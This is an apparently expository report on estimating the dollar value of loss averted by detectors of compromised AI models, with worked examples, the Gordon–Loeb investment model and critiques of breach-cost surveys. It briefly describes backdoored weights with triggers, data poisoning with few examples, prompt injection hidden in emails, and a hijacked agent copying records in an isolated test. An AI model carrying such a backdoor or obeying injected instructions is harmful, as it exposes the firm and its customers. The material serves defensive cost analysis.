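The threshold also failed to carry over to different tools. A detector trained on weather, news and geography tools caught none of the attacks on database-search tools, although its AUC there was 0.86. It still tended to rank attacks above safe runs, but its threshold was wrong for the new text. A firm that adopts a detector with a good AUC should therefore reset the threshold using its own data before relying on the alarms.

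## How averted loss is calculated

Averted loss combines the detection rate, the speed of the response and the cost of false alarms into a single dollar amount. The calculation is short, but some of the inputs are guesses, and different plausible guesses can change the result from a gain of more than a million dollars to a loss.

### The formula

Before subtracting the detector's own costs, an analyst can estimate averted loss as

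gross averted loss = compromises present × detection rate × probability of use × loss if used × share of loss still ahead

The number of compromises caught is the number present multiplied by the detection rate. The probability of use is the chance that an attacker would have exploited a compromise if nobody had detected it. For example, a backdoor does no harm if the attacker never sends the trigger. The loss if used is the total an exploited compromise would have cost the firm if it had continued until something other than this detection ended it. The share still ahead is the fraction of that loss that had not yet occurred when the compromise was detected.

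Time to mitigation affects the share of the loss that detection averts. Suppose an active backdoor costs a firm $5,000 a day and would have gone unnoticed for 40 days, for a total of $200,000. If the monitor raises an alarm after four days, 90% of the loss has yet to occur. But if the firm needs another four days to take the model offline, it averts only 80%, or $160,000. An analyst should therefore use the share of the loss remaining at containment whenever the response is slow. When an attacker uses a backdoor to copy a customer database, which may take minutes, that share could be close to zero even if the alarm comes the same day.

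Net averted loss is gross averted loss minus the costs of false alarms and of running the detector. Running costs include licences, computing, and staff time spent maintaining the detector and investigating real alarms.

### The example at the middle setting

At the middle setting, the hypothetical firm's scanner catches 90% of ten compromised models, and its false alarms cost about $50,000 a year. Suppose that attackers would have used every compromised model, that each would have cost $200,000, and that the scanner catches them before they do any harm. Then

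gross averted loss = 10 × 0.9 × 1 × $200,000 × 1 = $1.8 million

Subtracting $50,000 for false alarms leaves about $1.75 million before running costs. The expected-cost rule gives the same result, because under it the firm would lose $2 million without a scanner and $250,000 with one.

The result is much lower if compromises are rarer or attackers seldom use them.

| Compromised models per year | Probability of use | Gross averted loss | Cost of false alarms | Net, before running costs |
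|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $1,800,000 | $50,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 1 | 100% | $180,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $18,000 | $50,000 | −$32,000 |

False alarms cost the same in every row because almost all of the 10,000 models are clean regardless of what the attackers do. With one compromised model a year and a 10% chance of use, the middle setting costs more than it saves. The strict setting raises about ten false alarms a year and would still avert a net $9,000, so the firm should try a higher threshold before giving up the scanner. But running costs of $10,000 a year would exceed that gain.

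At the middle setting, the losses the scanner averts cover the cost of its false alarms if the firm receives at least 0.28 compromised models a year that attackers would use, or about one every three and a half years. A firm that has gone two years without an incident can't tell whether its rate is higher or lower.

The $200,000 is the average cost of a missed compromise, so it may already include compromises that nobody would have used. If attackers use one compromise in ten and each one they use costs $2 million, the average is $200,000 and the gross averted loss is still $1.8 million. Multiplying the $200,000 by 10% would then adjust for unused compromises twice.

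The opposite mistake is to take the average cost of actual breaches and assume that every compromise would have led to one. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of $4.99 million per breach. At that cost and a 100% probability of use, the firm's gross averted loss would be $44.9 million. If a breach costs $4.99 million, an average loss of $200,000 per missed compromise implies a probability of use of only 4%.

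### Attacks blocked and assets protected

Multiplying the number of attacks blocked by the cost of an attack can greatly exaggerate the averted loss. The firm's 109 alarms include 100 false ones. If it counted every alarm as a blocked attack worth $200,000, it would claim $21.8 million in averted loss, 12 times the gross figure.

Even when every alarm is real, counting alarms can overstate the averted loss. If one attacker uploads the same backdoored model under nine names to steal one database, the scanner may catch nine compromises, but the firm could have lost the database only once. Similarly, a filter may block the same prompt injection 1,000 times and avert at most one loss.

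The value of the protected assets usually overstates the averted loss, because most compromises would cost the owner only part of that value and some would cost nothing. A scanner that catches a backdoor in a service worth $50 million has averted a $50 million loss only if the attacker would have destroyed the service.

### Rare large losses

The average loss per compromise can be far from every individual loss. If 99 compromises cost $10,000 each and one costs $19.01 million, the total is $20 million and the average is $200,000.

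Suppose each compromise at the firm independently has a 1% chance of being the very expensive kind. In about 91% of years, none of the nine compromises the scanner catches is expensive, and the scanner averts $90,000, or $40,000 after subtracting the cost of false alarms. In the other 9% of years, it averts more than $19 million. The long-run average is $1.8 million a year, although the amount in any single year is far from that average.

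The firm could therefore easily misjudge the average from its own records. If it has records of 100 past compromises, there is a 37% chance that none of them was expensive, and it would then estimate the average at $10,000. If it has records of only 50 and one was expensive, it would estimate the average at $390,000.

The formula also overstates averted loss if the detector catches mostly compromises that would cause small losses. Suppose nine of the year's ten compromises are crude and would cost $10,000 each, and the tenth, made by a skilled attacker, would cost $1.91 million. The average loss is again $200,000. If the scanner catches only the nine crude ones, its detection rate is 90% and the formula gives $1.8 million, but the scanner has averted only $90,000. The firm can avoid this error by applying the formula separately to each kind of compromise and adding up the results.

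Bad years are worse when attacks arrive in clusters. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) use a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. In one of their illustrations, the background rate is 27 attacks per period, and each attack triggers an average of 0.6 more, which can trigger others. The long-run average is therefore 27 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 67.5 attacks per period, with busy and quiet spells. A firm that downloads models would face a busy spell if an attacker published dozens of versions of a backdoored model at once.

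Callegaro and colleagues assume that the size of a loss does not depend on how many attacks are under way. They acknowledge that attacks may be more damaging when there are more of them, but they found too little public data on cyber losses to model this.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

A firm can also use averted loss to decide how much to spend on protection. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the model for this decision that later researchers have most often extended. In their model, L is the probability of an attack on a set of information multiplied by the loss if the attack succeeds, and v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm's expected loss is then v × L.

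If the firm spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. The benefits are

expected benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L

expected net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

They correspond to gross and net averted loss, for a defence that prevents breaches instead of detecting compromises.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. They worked out this point for two families of breach function, in which α and β describe how productive the spending is:

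- S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β
- S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

In both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 36.8%) of the expected loss.

The function v^(αz + 1) shows where the limit comes from. It equals v × e^(−kz), where k = −α × ln v, so each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. One more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar when k × v × L × e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL) ÷ k. Writing y for kvL, the share of the expected loss that the firm should spend is

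z ÷ (v × L) = ln y ÷ y

This share is largest when y = e, where it equals 1/e. When y is lower, security spending is less productive, so the firm should spend less. When y is higher, the firm can get most of the available protection by spending a smaller share of the expected loss.

The best amount to spend is often well below this limit. Suppose the breach function is v ÷ (αz + 1) with α = 0.00001, L is $400,000, and every attack would succeed without this spending. The best amount to spend is then $100,000, or 25% of the firm's expected loss. This halves the expected loss to $200,000, for a net benefit of $100,000.

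Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems. With the function v^(αz + 1) and the same values of α and L, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. It has little risk to remove when v is below 10%, and reducing the risk is too expensive when v is above 70%.

Without a scanner, the hypothetical firm's expected losses in the table's three cases are $2 million, $200,000 and $20,000. The limits, at 36.8% of each loss, are about $736,000, $73,600 and $7,400. False alarms at the middle setting cost $50,000, which is within the first two limits but far over the third. At the strict setting they cost $5,000, which is within all three. This is only a rough check, because the model assumes that spending can be adjusted smoothly and that there are no fixed costs, while the scanner has three fixed settings.

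### Counterexamples to the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He considered threats that a firm can eliminate completely by spending b dollars, with the breach function

S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for z below b

When k is just above 2, the best amount to spend can approach half of the expected loss. For example, suppose the expected loss and b are both $100,000 and k is 2. Spending $50,000 reduces the expected loss to $25,000, for a total cost of $75,000. Spending either $40,000 or $60,000 gives a total of $76,000.

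This function reaches zero, which Gordon and Loeb's assumptions do not allow, but Willemson explained how to adjust its tail so that it satisfies those assumptions without changing the best amount to spend. If he also dropped a technical condition on the function's smoothness, k could approach 1 and the best amount could approach 100% of the expected loss. Risk then falls almost in a straight line as spending rises, so a firm with an expected loss of $100,000 could reasonably spend $90,000 to eliminate it. Hausken's earlier counterexamples departed further from the original assumptions.

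Lelarge and Baryshnikov later found a general condition under which the limit holds. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the breach function must be log-convex, meaning that its logarithm is straight or curves upwards. Each extra dollar then removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families meet this condition, but Willemson's function does not, because the last few dollars before b remove all the remaining risk.

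A firm would need to know its own breach function to tell whether the limit applies, and Willemson sees no reason to think that either of the original families describes a real system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) suggests the more practical method of considering spending one step at a time, though this still requires an estimate of what each step achieves. In one case, a firm faces a 20% chance of losing $100 million. The first $1 million spent on security halves that chance and so averts an expected $10 million. The second and third steps, also $1 million each, avert $3.3 million and $1.7 million. The fourth averts only the $1 million it costs, so the firm should stop there, having spent $4 million, or 20% of its original expected loss.

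The original model also excludes catastrophic losses. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which would be indifferent between a guaranteed $50,000 and an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000. The 37% limit therefore doesn't apply to a company that a single loss could bankrupt.

### How likely attacks on models are

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that attacks on models are too unlikely for most companies to need expensive defences. They mainly object to robust training, which makes a model resist inputs altered to fool it. They estimate that it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and it usually makes the model less accurate.

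Averted loss is the difference between the expected cost of errors with and without robust training. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If an attack costs no more than any other error, robust training reduces the expected loss only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p, and the cost of extra computing makes that limit stricter. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points before computing costs, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

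This result depends heavily on the assumption that an attack and an ordinary error cost the same. If an attack costs 100 times as much, by the same comparison robust training is still worthwhile if it reduces accuracy by up to 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, such as when a criminal moves a fraudulent loan abroad.

In the 2025 version, Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to rate several kinds of attack for an average company. They consider it realistic that an attacker with limited knowledge of a model will alter inputs to fool it. They put the probability of data poisoning at about zero, because attackers have easier options and companies can check who labels their data or go back to an earlier version. They also argue that an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. But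 in experiments, 250 poisoned examples were enough to poison models of very different sizes, which weakens this last argument.

They also rate the risk from poisoning as about zero despite its large potential cost, which is safe only if the probability is small enough to offset the size of the loss. In one of their case studies, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 of losing that much is an expected loss of $77,000 a year, more than the hypothetical firm's false alarms cost. But the case also supports their view that robust training is often unnecessary, because they think fingerprints or in-person registration would have greatly reduced the risk.

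*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. Researchers often fool a model by using its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. The team reviewed about 4,600 of 9,174 web pages from July 2022 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, stopping when they had 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool it. Most used simple tricks, such as restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping images (20). The team also searched the AI Incident Database, which then had more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

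This is good evidence that attackers use simple methods when those work, but weaker evidence that they never use sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain, so they would have missed any that it classified as harmless with high confidence. They also acknowledge that they cannot prove how an attacker made a given page. The incident database has a similar gap because attacks that nobody notices go unreported.

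Simple methods also reduce the effort an attack takes, which makes attacks more likely. In a competition the same team analysed, a person working alone got ten phishing pages past all seven detectors within 12 days. An attacker who hides a command in a model file or a plain-English instruction in an email doesn't need gradients either.

More recent survey data suggest that attacks on AI systems are not rare. IBM (2026) reported that more than one in five organisations in its annual survey had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. The previous year's share was about one in eight, according to Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026). More than half of the affected organisations reported a direct financial loss.

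Every organisation in the survey had had a data breach, so 20% is not the chance that an ordinary company will suffer such an attack. If one organisation in ten has a breach in a given year, 20% of those would be 2% of all organisations.

Many of these incidents also involved no tampering with a model. The most common causes IBM lists are compromised applications, plug-ins or software interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, concludes that the problem rarely starts with the model. The most expensive incidents, averaging $6.07 million, were model inversion attacks, in which an attacker extracts training data from a model. These are thefts, so a detector that looks for compromises would not avert them. Prompt injections, which are compromises, were the second most expensive.

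The survey therefore indicates that attackers do target AI systems, and it supports the finding that they prefer easy routes. It gives no rate for backdoors in model weights, and Matsuoka found no publicly confirmed case of one in a released model. Raff and colleagues also exempt governments, banks and companies that supply models to others from their advice. The hypothetical firm downloads 10,000 models a year from such suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could reach the firm.

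Their argument against robust training is also weaker against a scanner, which costs much less and does not reduce the model's accuracy. They themselves recommend cheap checks, such as auditing a random sample of a model's predictions.

The averted-loss formula should use a separate probability of use for each route of attack. Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as someone loads the file, so its probability of use is close to 100%. A backdoor in the weights also requires the attacker to get the trigger to a model that the firm is using, so 10% might be a reasonable guess. If eight of the ten compromised models contain malicious code and two have backdoors, attackers would use 8.2 of them on average, and the gross averted loss at the middle setting is about $1.48 million. The gross averted loss falls to $180,000 if all ten have backdoors.

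## Why averted loss is hard to establish

A firm can observe what it lost with its detector in place, but not what it would have lost over the same period without it. Every figure for averted loss therefore relies on a guess about the unobserved loss or on a comparison with other firms or periods.

### Errors in counting prevented losses

No one can observe the same year without the detector, and the easiest substitute is a count of what the detector caught. False alarms and repeated attempts inflate this count, which is how the hypothetical firm could claim $21.8 million in averted loss from 109 alarms. Even a count of only its nine confirmed compromises can overstate or understate the averted loss.

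Another defence might have stopped some of the nine. Suppose the firm would lose $2 million a year with no defences, its scanner stops 90% of compromises before they do harm, and a monitor working independently of the scanner stops half.

| Defences in place | Annual loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 |
| Monitor only | $1,000,000 |
| Scanner only | $200,000 |
| Both | $100,000 |

Used alone, the scanner averts $1.8 million in losses and the monitor averts $1 million. If each product's seller quoted its figure, the claims would total $2.8 million, more than the firm could have lost. Adding the scanner to the monitor averts only another $900,000, and adding the monitor to the scanner averts only another $100,000. A firm deciding whether to renew its scanner should use the $900,000 figure, because it will still have the monitor if it doesn't renew.

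Attackers may also move to other targets. Suppose the people behind six of the nine compromised models offer them to other companies instead and cause the same average loss of $200,000 there. The hypothetical firm has still averted $1.8 million, but all the companies together have averted only $600,000. A government, or an insurer that covers the other companies, has to count the losses that moved, although the firm can reasonably ignore them. Detection can also protect companies that have no scanner, if the firm reports the nine models and the hosting site deletes them.

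An attacker can change methods and still target the same firm. If scanning model files leads attackers to hide instructions in emails instead, the firm's losses from model files will fall and its losses from prompt injection will rise. A report that covers only model files would count the fall as averted loss.

Counting caught models underestimates averted loss when the scanner deters attackers. Suppose attackers learn of the scanner and submit four compromised models a year instead of ten. The scanner catches 3.6 of them on average, which gives an averted loss of $720,000 by this count. Without the scanner the firm would have lost $2 million, and with it the firm loses $80,000, so the true averted loss is $1.92 million. A scanner that deterred everyone would catch nothing, and the firm's records would look the same as if nobody had ever tried to attack it, or as if the scanner had missed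 every attack.

### IBM's study as a test case

Surveys of breached companies seem to provide the missing comparison between companies with better and worse defences. The best-known is IBM's annual study, which SecureWorld describes as the report security teams use to justify next year's budget.

Press reports disagree about the average cost of a breach in the 2026 edition. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million, up from $4.99 million the year before. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives $4.99 million as the 2026 average for all breaches and $6 million as the average for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

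Two comparisons in the study look like measurements of averted loss. IBM reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at those that used none. According to Baker Donelson, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for those that took less time.

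IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the $1.93 million difference between extensive users of security AI and non-users as an average saving per breach, as if the technology had caused it. But the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose a breach costs $4 million at a well-run organisation and $7.2 million at a badly run one, whether or not it uses security AI. If 80% of the extensive users are well run but only 20% of the non-users are, the averages will be $4.64 million and $6.56 million. The difference is $1.92 million, almost exactly IBM's figure, even though the technology saves nothing in this example.

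IBM acknowledged in its 2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report that its analysis left out some variables, including characteristics of the organisations, and that it could not determine how much of the results they explained. Statisticians often use regression to adjust for such differences. The Ponemon Institute, which conducts the study, has argued that regression is hard to justify when the data do not come from a scientific sample. It uses simpler statistics, so the differences between organisations remain in the results.

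The true effect could also be larger than $1.93 million. Banks, for example, may buy more security technology because skilled criminals target them, which would make the technology look less useful than it is. The figure covers AI and automation across all security work, so it is weak evidence of how much loss a scanner for backdoors in models would avert.

### Why breached firms cannot show prevented breaches

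Every organisation in IBM's study had a breach. If a detector prevents breaches altogether, the firms it helped most are missing from the sample, and the remaining firms can make the detector look harmful.

Suppose 100 firms are each about to suffer a breach. Eighty of the breaches would cost $1 million each and 20 would cost $10 million each, for a total of $280 million and an average of $2.8 million. A detector stops 75 of the small breaches and 10 of the large ones. The remaining 15 cost $105 million, or $7 million each. The detector has averted $175 million in losses, but in a survey of breached firms, the average breach would cost 2.5 times as much at firms with the detector as at firms without it.

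Researchers need data on both breached and unbreached firms to estimate how many breaches a defence prevents. Even if security AI caused the whole $1.93 million difference, that figure would measure only how much it reduces the cost of a breach that has already happened.

### The 200-day comparison

A quick response plausibly reduces the cost of a breach, since an attacker with less time can usually do less damage. But the $1.33 million gap in cost between long and short breaches doesn't measure that effect, because some breaches are harder to find and more expensive for the same reason. An attack that spreads across several cloud services takes longer to investigate and affects more customers. Breaches of data stored in several places lasted an average of 256 days, nine more than the average for all breaches.

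IBM's definition of cost also accounts for part of the link between longer cases and higher costs, because it includes the cost of the investigation. A case that occupies specialists for ten months costs more than one they settle in a week, even if the attacker does the same damage in both.

Baker Donelson describes the relationship as a correlation, but *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a security-automation specialist at Swimlane who takes the findings as proof that "hesitation costs". He cites the $1.93 million and breaches that were 65 days shorter at organisations that used security AI extensively. Adding the $1.93 million to the $1.33 million would count some of the same breaches twice, because organisations with extensive security AI also tend to have shorter breaches.

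IBM also puts the average cost of a breach at $1,100 an hour. At that rate, shortening a breach by 65 days would save about $1.7 million. The actual saving could be smaller, because the average includes many expenses, such as notifying customers and paying regulators' fines, that may be almost the same after 180 days as after 245. The rate is also doubtful, since $4.99 million spread over 247 days comes to about $840 an hour.

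Year-to-year changes are equally hard to interpret. The average cost of a breach in the UK fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million, and IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) suggests that investment in security is helping. By the same reasoning, the 12% rise in the worldwide average would suggest that it is not. National samples are also small. About 48 of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition were British, and in a sample that small, an extra £7.7 million in the cost of a single breach could raise the average by £160,000, as much as the UK average fell. The 2026 average for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg is based on 34 organisations (IBM, 2026).

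### How a few answers dominate a loss survey

A firm also needs to know what an undetected compromise would have cost, and it may take that figure from a survey. Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that such surveys are often worthless because one or two respondents can account for most of the estimated loss.

If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Errors do not cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount.

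In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. It discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and one because it did not match the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the estimate to about $53 billion, close to the Commission's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. Without them, losses seem to have fallen sharply in 2006 and then recovered.

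Survey errors distort estimates more when the event is rare. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% make up an experience of it, half of the reported cases are fictitious. A larger survey would have the same proportion of made-up cases. Victims may also be more likely to respond than other people. If they are five times as likely and the crime is rare, the survey's estimate will be about five times the true rate.

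Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median. In complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, a ratio of almost ten, which indicates that a few people suffered most of the losses. They advise discarding any estimate that gives a mean without a median or another measure of concentration. In the earlier example, where 99 compromises cost $10,000 each and one costs $19.01 million, the ratio is 20.

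Their criticism applies only partly to IBM's study. They mainly examined consumer surveys from before 2010, which extrapolated from a few answers to a whole population, while IBM averages costs across organisations. For the 2025 edition, IBM's researchers conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, almost six at each, so one careless interviewee had less influence. The researchers also excluded very small and very large breaches, keeping only those that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

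Excluding very large breaches makes IBM's average more stable but removes the rare, enormous losses that can dominate a firm's risk. IBM warns against using its cost-per-record figure for breaches of millions of records. The remaining costs are partly guesses, because interviewees marked each category of cost on a number line instead of supplying accounts, and the researchers extrapolated the value of lost customers. IBM did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and it believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes.

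### Evidence that security controls work

Researchers have tried to gather better evidence for ordinary security measures, and their results suggest that doing the same for detectors of compromised models will be difficult.

*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) looked for studies showing which security measures reduce harm and concluded that the existing evidence was not enough to tell. It also showed that simple statistical relationships can be spurious. For instance, many firms improve their security only after a breach, so a survey may find that the firms with the most protection have had the most breaches.

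*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a later review of 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry, reaches more hopeful conclusions. It looks for measures that several studies ranked highly. Reducing the number of ways into a network came first, and installing security updates quickly came second. Monitoring, the measure closest to detection, also did fairly well. In the broker Marsh's study of insurance claims, two kinds of monitoring ranked third and fourth among 11 measures. However, the review found too little evidence to recommend any particular kind of monitoring.

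Calculating averted loss from a detection rate can be misleading, as studies of multi-factor authentication suggest. This measure requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of all 11 measures. Organisations may have applied it inconsistently or faced more skilled attackers. A scanner that catches 90% of compromised models could likewise reduce a company's losses by much less than 90% if staff can load models without scanning them.

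Another result shows how a security tool can appear more effective than it is because the organisations using it are well run. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the review suggests that the organisations using it had better security generally and were therefore better able to recover.

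None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Many came from companies with products to sell, and a company is unlikely to publish a finding that its own product failed. Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) describes the same gap in public policy, where governments cannot say how secure computer systems are or which of their interventions reduce harm most.

### Randomised and staggered introduction

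In a randomised trial, researchers would choose at random which firms receive a detector, then compare the losses of firms with and without one. Well-run firms, large firms and firms that attract skilled attackers would be about equally common in both groups, so if the trial were large enough, researchers could attribute the difference in losses to the detector.

The trial would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of firms without the detector suffer a costly compromise each year and the detector halves that share. Researchers would need about 435 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 1% of firms without the detector suffer one, they would need about 4,700 in each group. Measuring the loss in dollars instead of counting incidents would take many more firms, because a few very expensive cases could determine the result.

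The hypothetical firm couldn't run a useful trial alone. If it scanned a random half of its 10,000 models, each half would contain only about five compromised ones, too few for a reliable comparison of losses. The firm would also be knowingly accepting the risk from the half it left unscanned.

Staggered introduction is easier to justify, because every firm eventually gets the detector and a lottery decides only when. A large company could do the same across its branches. Researchers then compare, within the same month, the firms or branches that have the detector with those still waiting for it. Comparing each firm only with its own past would be less reliable, because attackers' methods and numbers change over time.

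Both designs can produce a wrong estimate if attackers change targets. Suppose there are two equal groups of firms, each group would suffer 10 attacks, and a detector in one group diverts four of its attacks to the other. The groups suffer six and 14 attacks, so the trial shows a difference of eight. The protected firms have avoided only four attacks, and the total is still 20. To measure this effect, researchers could introduce the detector across whole regions or industries and check whether attacks increase elsewhere, though they would have far fewer groups to compare.

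### Insurance claims and natural experiments

Unlike IBM's study, insurers' records include firms that suffered no loss as well as firms that did. A claim also represents a real cost, while an alarm may not. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of customers that ran their own Microsoft email server made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those that used Google's online email.

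The firms chose their own email providers, so the gap doesn't show the effect of changing provider. The review describes a study of web hosting companies in which differences in size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An analyst who compares claims without adjusting for size may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of size. Claims also omit losses that don't exceed the deductible, incidents the insurer resolved without a formal claim, and anything the policy doesn't cover. An insurer could learn more by offering a model scanner to randomly chosen customers and comparing their later claims with those of other customers.

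When researchers can't run a trial, they sometimes look for an outside event that caused some firms to improve their security for reasons unrelated to their own past breaches. Gandal and colleagues did this with a survey of Israeli firms, using answers about a cybersecurity directive to isolate differences in protection that were not simply a response to an earlier attack. They found that firms with more security measures were less likely to suffer a breach. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that adopting six basic measures reduced the share of firms that fell victim from 80% to 42%.

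This method works only if the directive affected breaches solely through the security measures. If it also made firms more willing to look for breaches or admit to them, the estimate would be biased. The survey also relied on firms' own reports, and it measured the chance of an incident, not the money lost. To estimate averted loss, an analyst would still have to multiply the result by a separate estimate of cost.

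### Letting a planted compromise run

A firm can observe part of the missing comparison directly by letting a planted compromise cause as much damage as it can in an isolated copy of its systems, with invented customer records and no outside connection. The firm runs the same attack twice, once with the detector on and once with it off.

Suppose a hijacked agent copies 200 records a minute. With the detector off, the agent runs for eight hours, until a routine restart ends the task, and copies 96,000 records. With the detector on, staff stop the agent after six minutes, when it has copied 1,200. The detector averts 98.75% of the damage in this test.

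A staged attack on a copy of the system shows more clearly than the other methods described here how much of the loss is still to come when a detector raises the alarm. It also shows whether other defences would have stopped the attack, if the copy includes them. But because the firm chose when and how to attack, the test can't show how often real attackers come, whether they would act as quickly, or whether the detector deters them. The invented customers also won't leave or sue, so the firm must still assume a price for each stolen record.

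### The contrast with payment fraud

When a scanner blocks a compromised model, nothing records how much money was at stake, and the attacker is unlikely to reveal the plan. By contrast, a bank that blocks a suspicious $2,000 card payment knows the amount at stake and can ask the customer whether the payment was genuine.

Even for a bank, the averted loss differs from the sum blocked. Suppose a bank blocks payments worth $10 million in a year, and customers confirm that $6 million of these were fraudulent. Another check would have stopped 10% of the fraudulent sum anyway, and the bank would have later recovered 20% of the remaining $5.4 million. Its averted loss is therefore about $4.3 million, less than half of the sum it blocked. The figure is lower still if the thieves then succeeded with other cards.

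The bank can check most of these adjustments using its own records. It could also let a small random sample of flagged payments through and see how many are fraudulent, since it can cap its loss on each. A firm can't safely do that with flagged models, because a single one could cost it millions.

### Reporting a range

Here, a compromise "would have caused a loss" if an attacker would have used it and no other defence would have stopped the attack. A single figure for averted loss doesn't show how much of it is assumption. The hypothetical firm could publish low, central and high estimates and say where each input came from.

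| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises caught per year | 9 | 9 | 9 | Confirmed cases |
| Share that would have caused a loss | 5% | 40% | 80% | Judgement |
| Average loss in those cases | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Isolated tests and judgement |
| Gross averted loss | $45,000 | $1,800,000 | $7,200,000 | Calculated |
| Cost of false alarms | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Staff records |
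| Net, before running costs | −$5,000 | $1,750,000 | $7,150,000 | Calculated |

The central estimate matches the earlier assumption of $200,000 per missed compromise, which is 40% of $500,000. The low and high estimates combine the extreme values of both uncertain inputs, so the result is probably between them. Changing one input at a time shows what further research would be worth. If the share were 5% but the average loss stayed at $500,000, the net figure would be $175,000.

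The firm should also state which defences it assumes would remain without the scanner, whether it counts only its own losses, and how it accounts for attackers who were deterred. The table leaves out deterrence, so even the high estimate is not an upper limit.

The firm may not need to narrow the range to decide whether to keep the scanner. False alarms cost the firm about $5,600 for each compromise caught, so the scanner covers that cost if those compromises would otherwise have cost more than that on average. People who disagree about whether the average is $50,000 or $500,000 can still agree that it is above $5,600.
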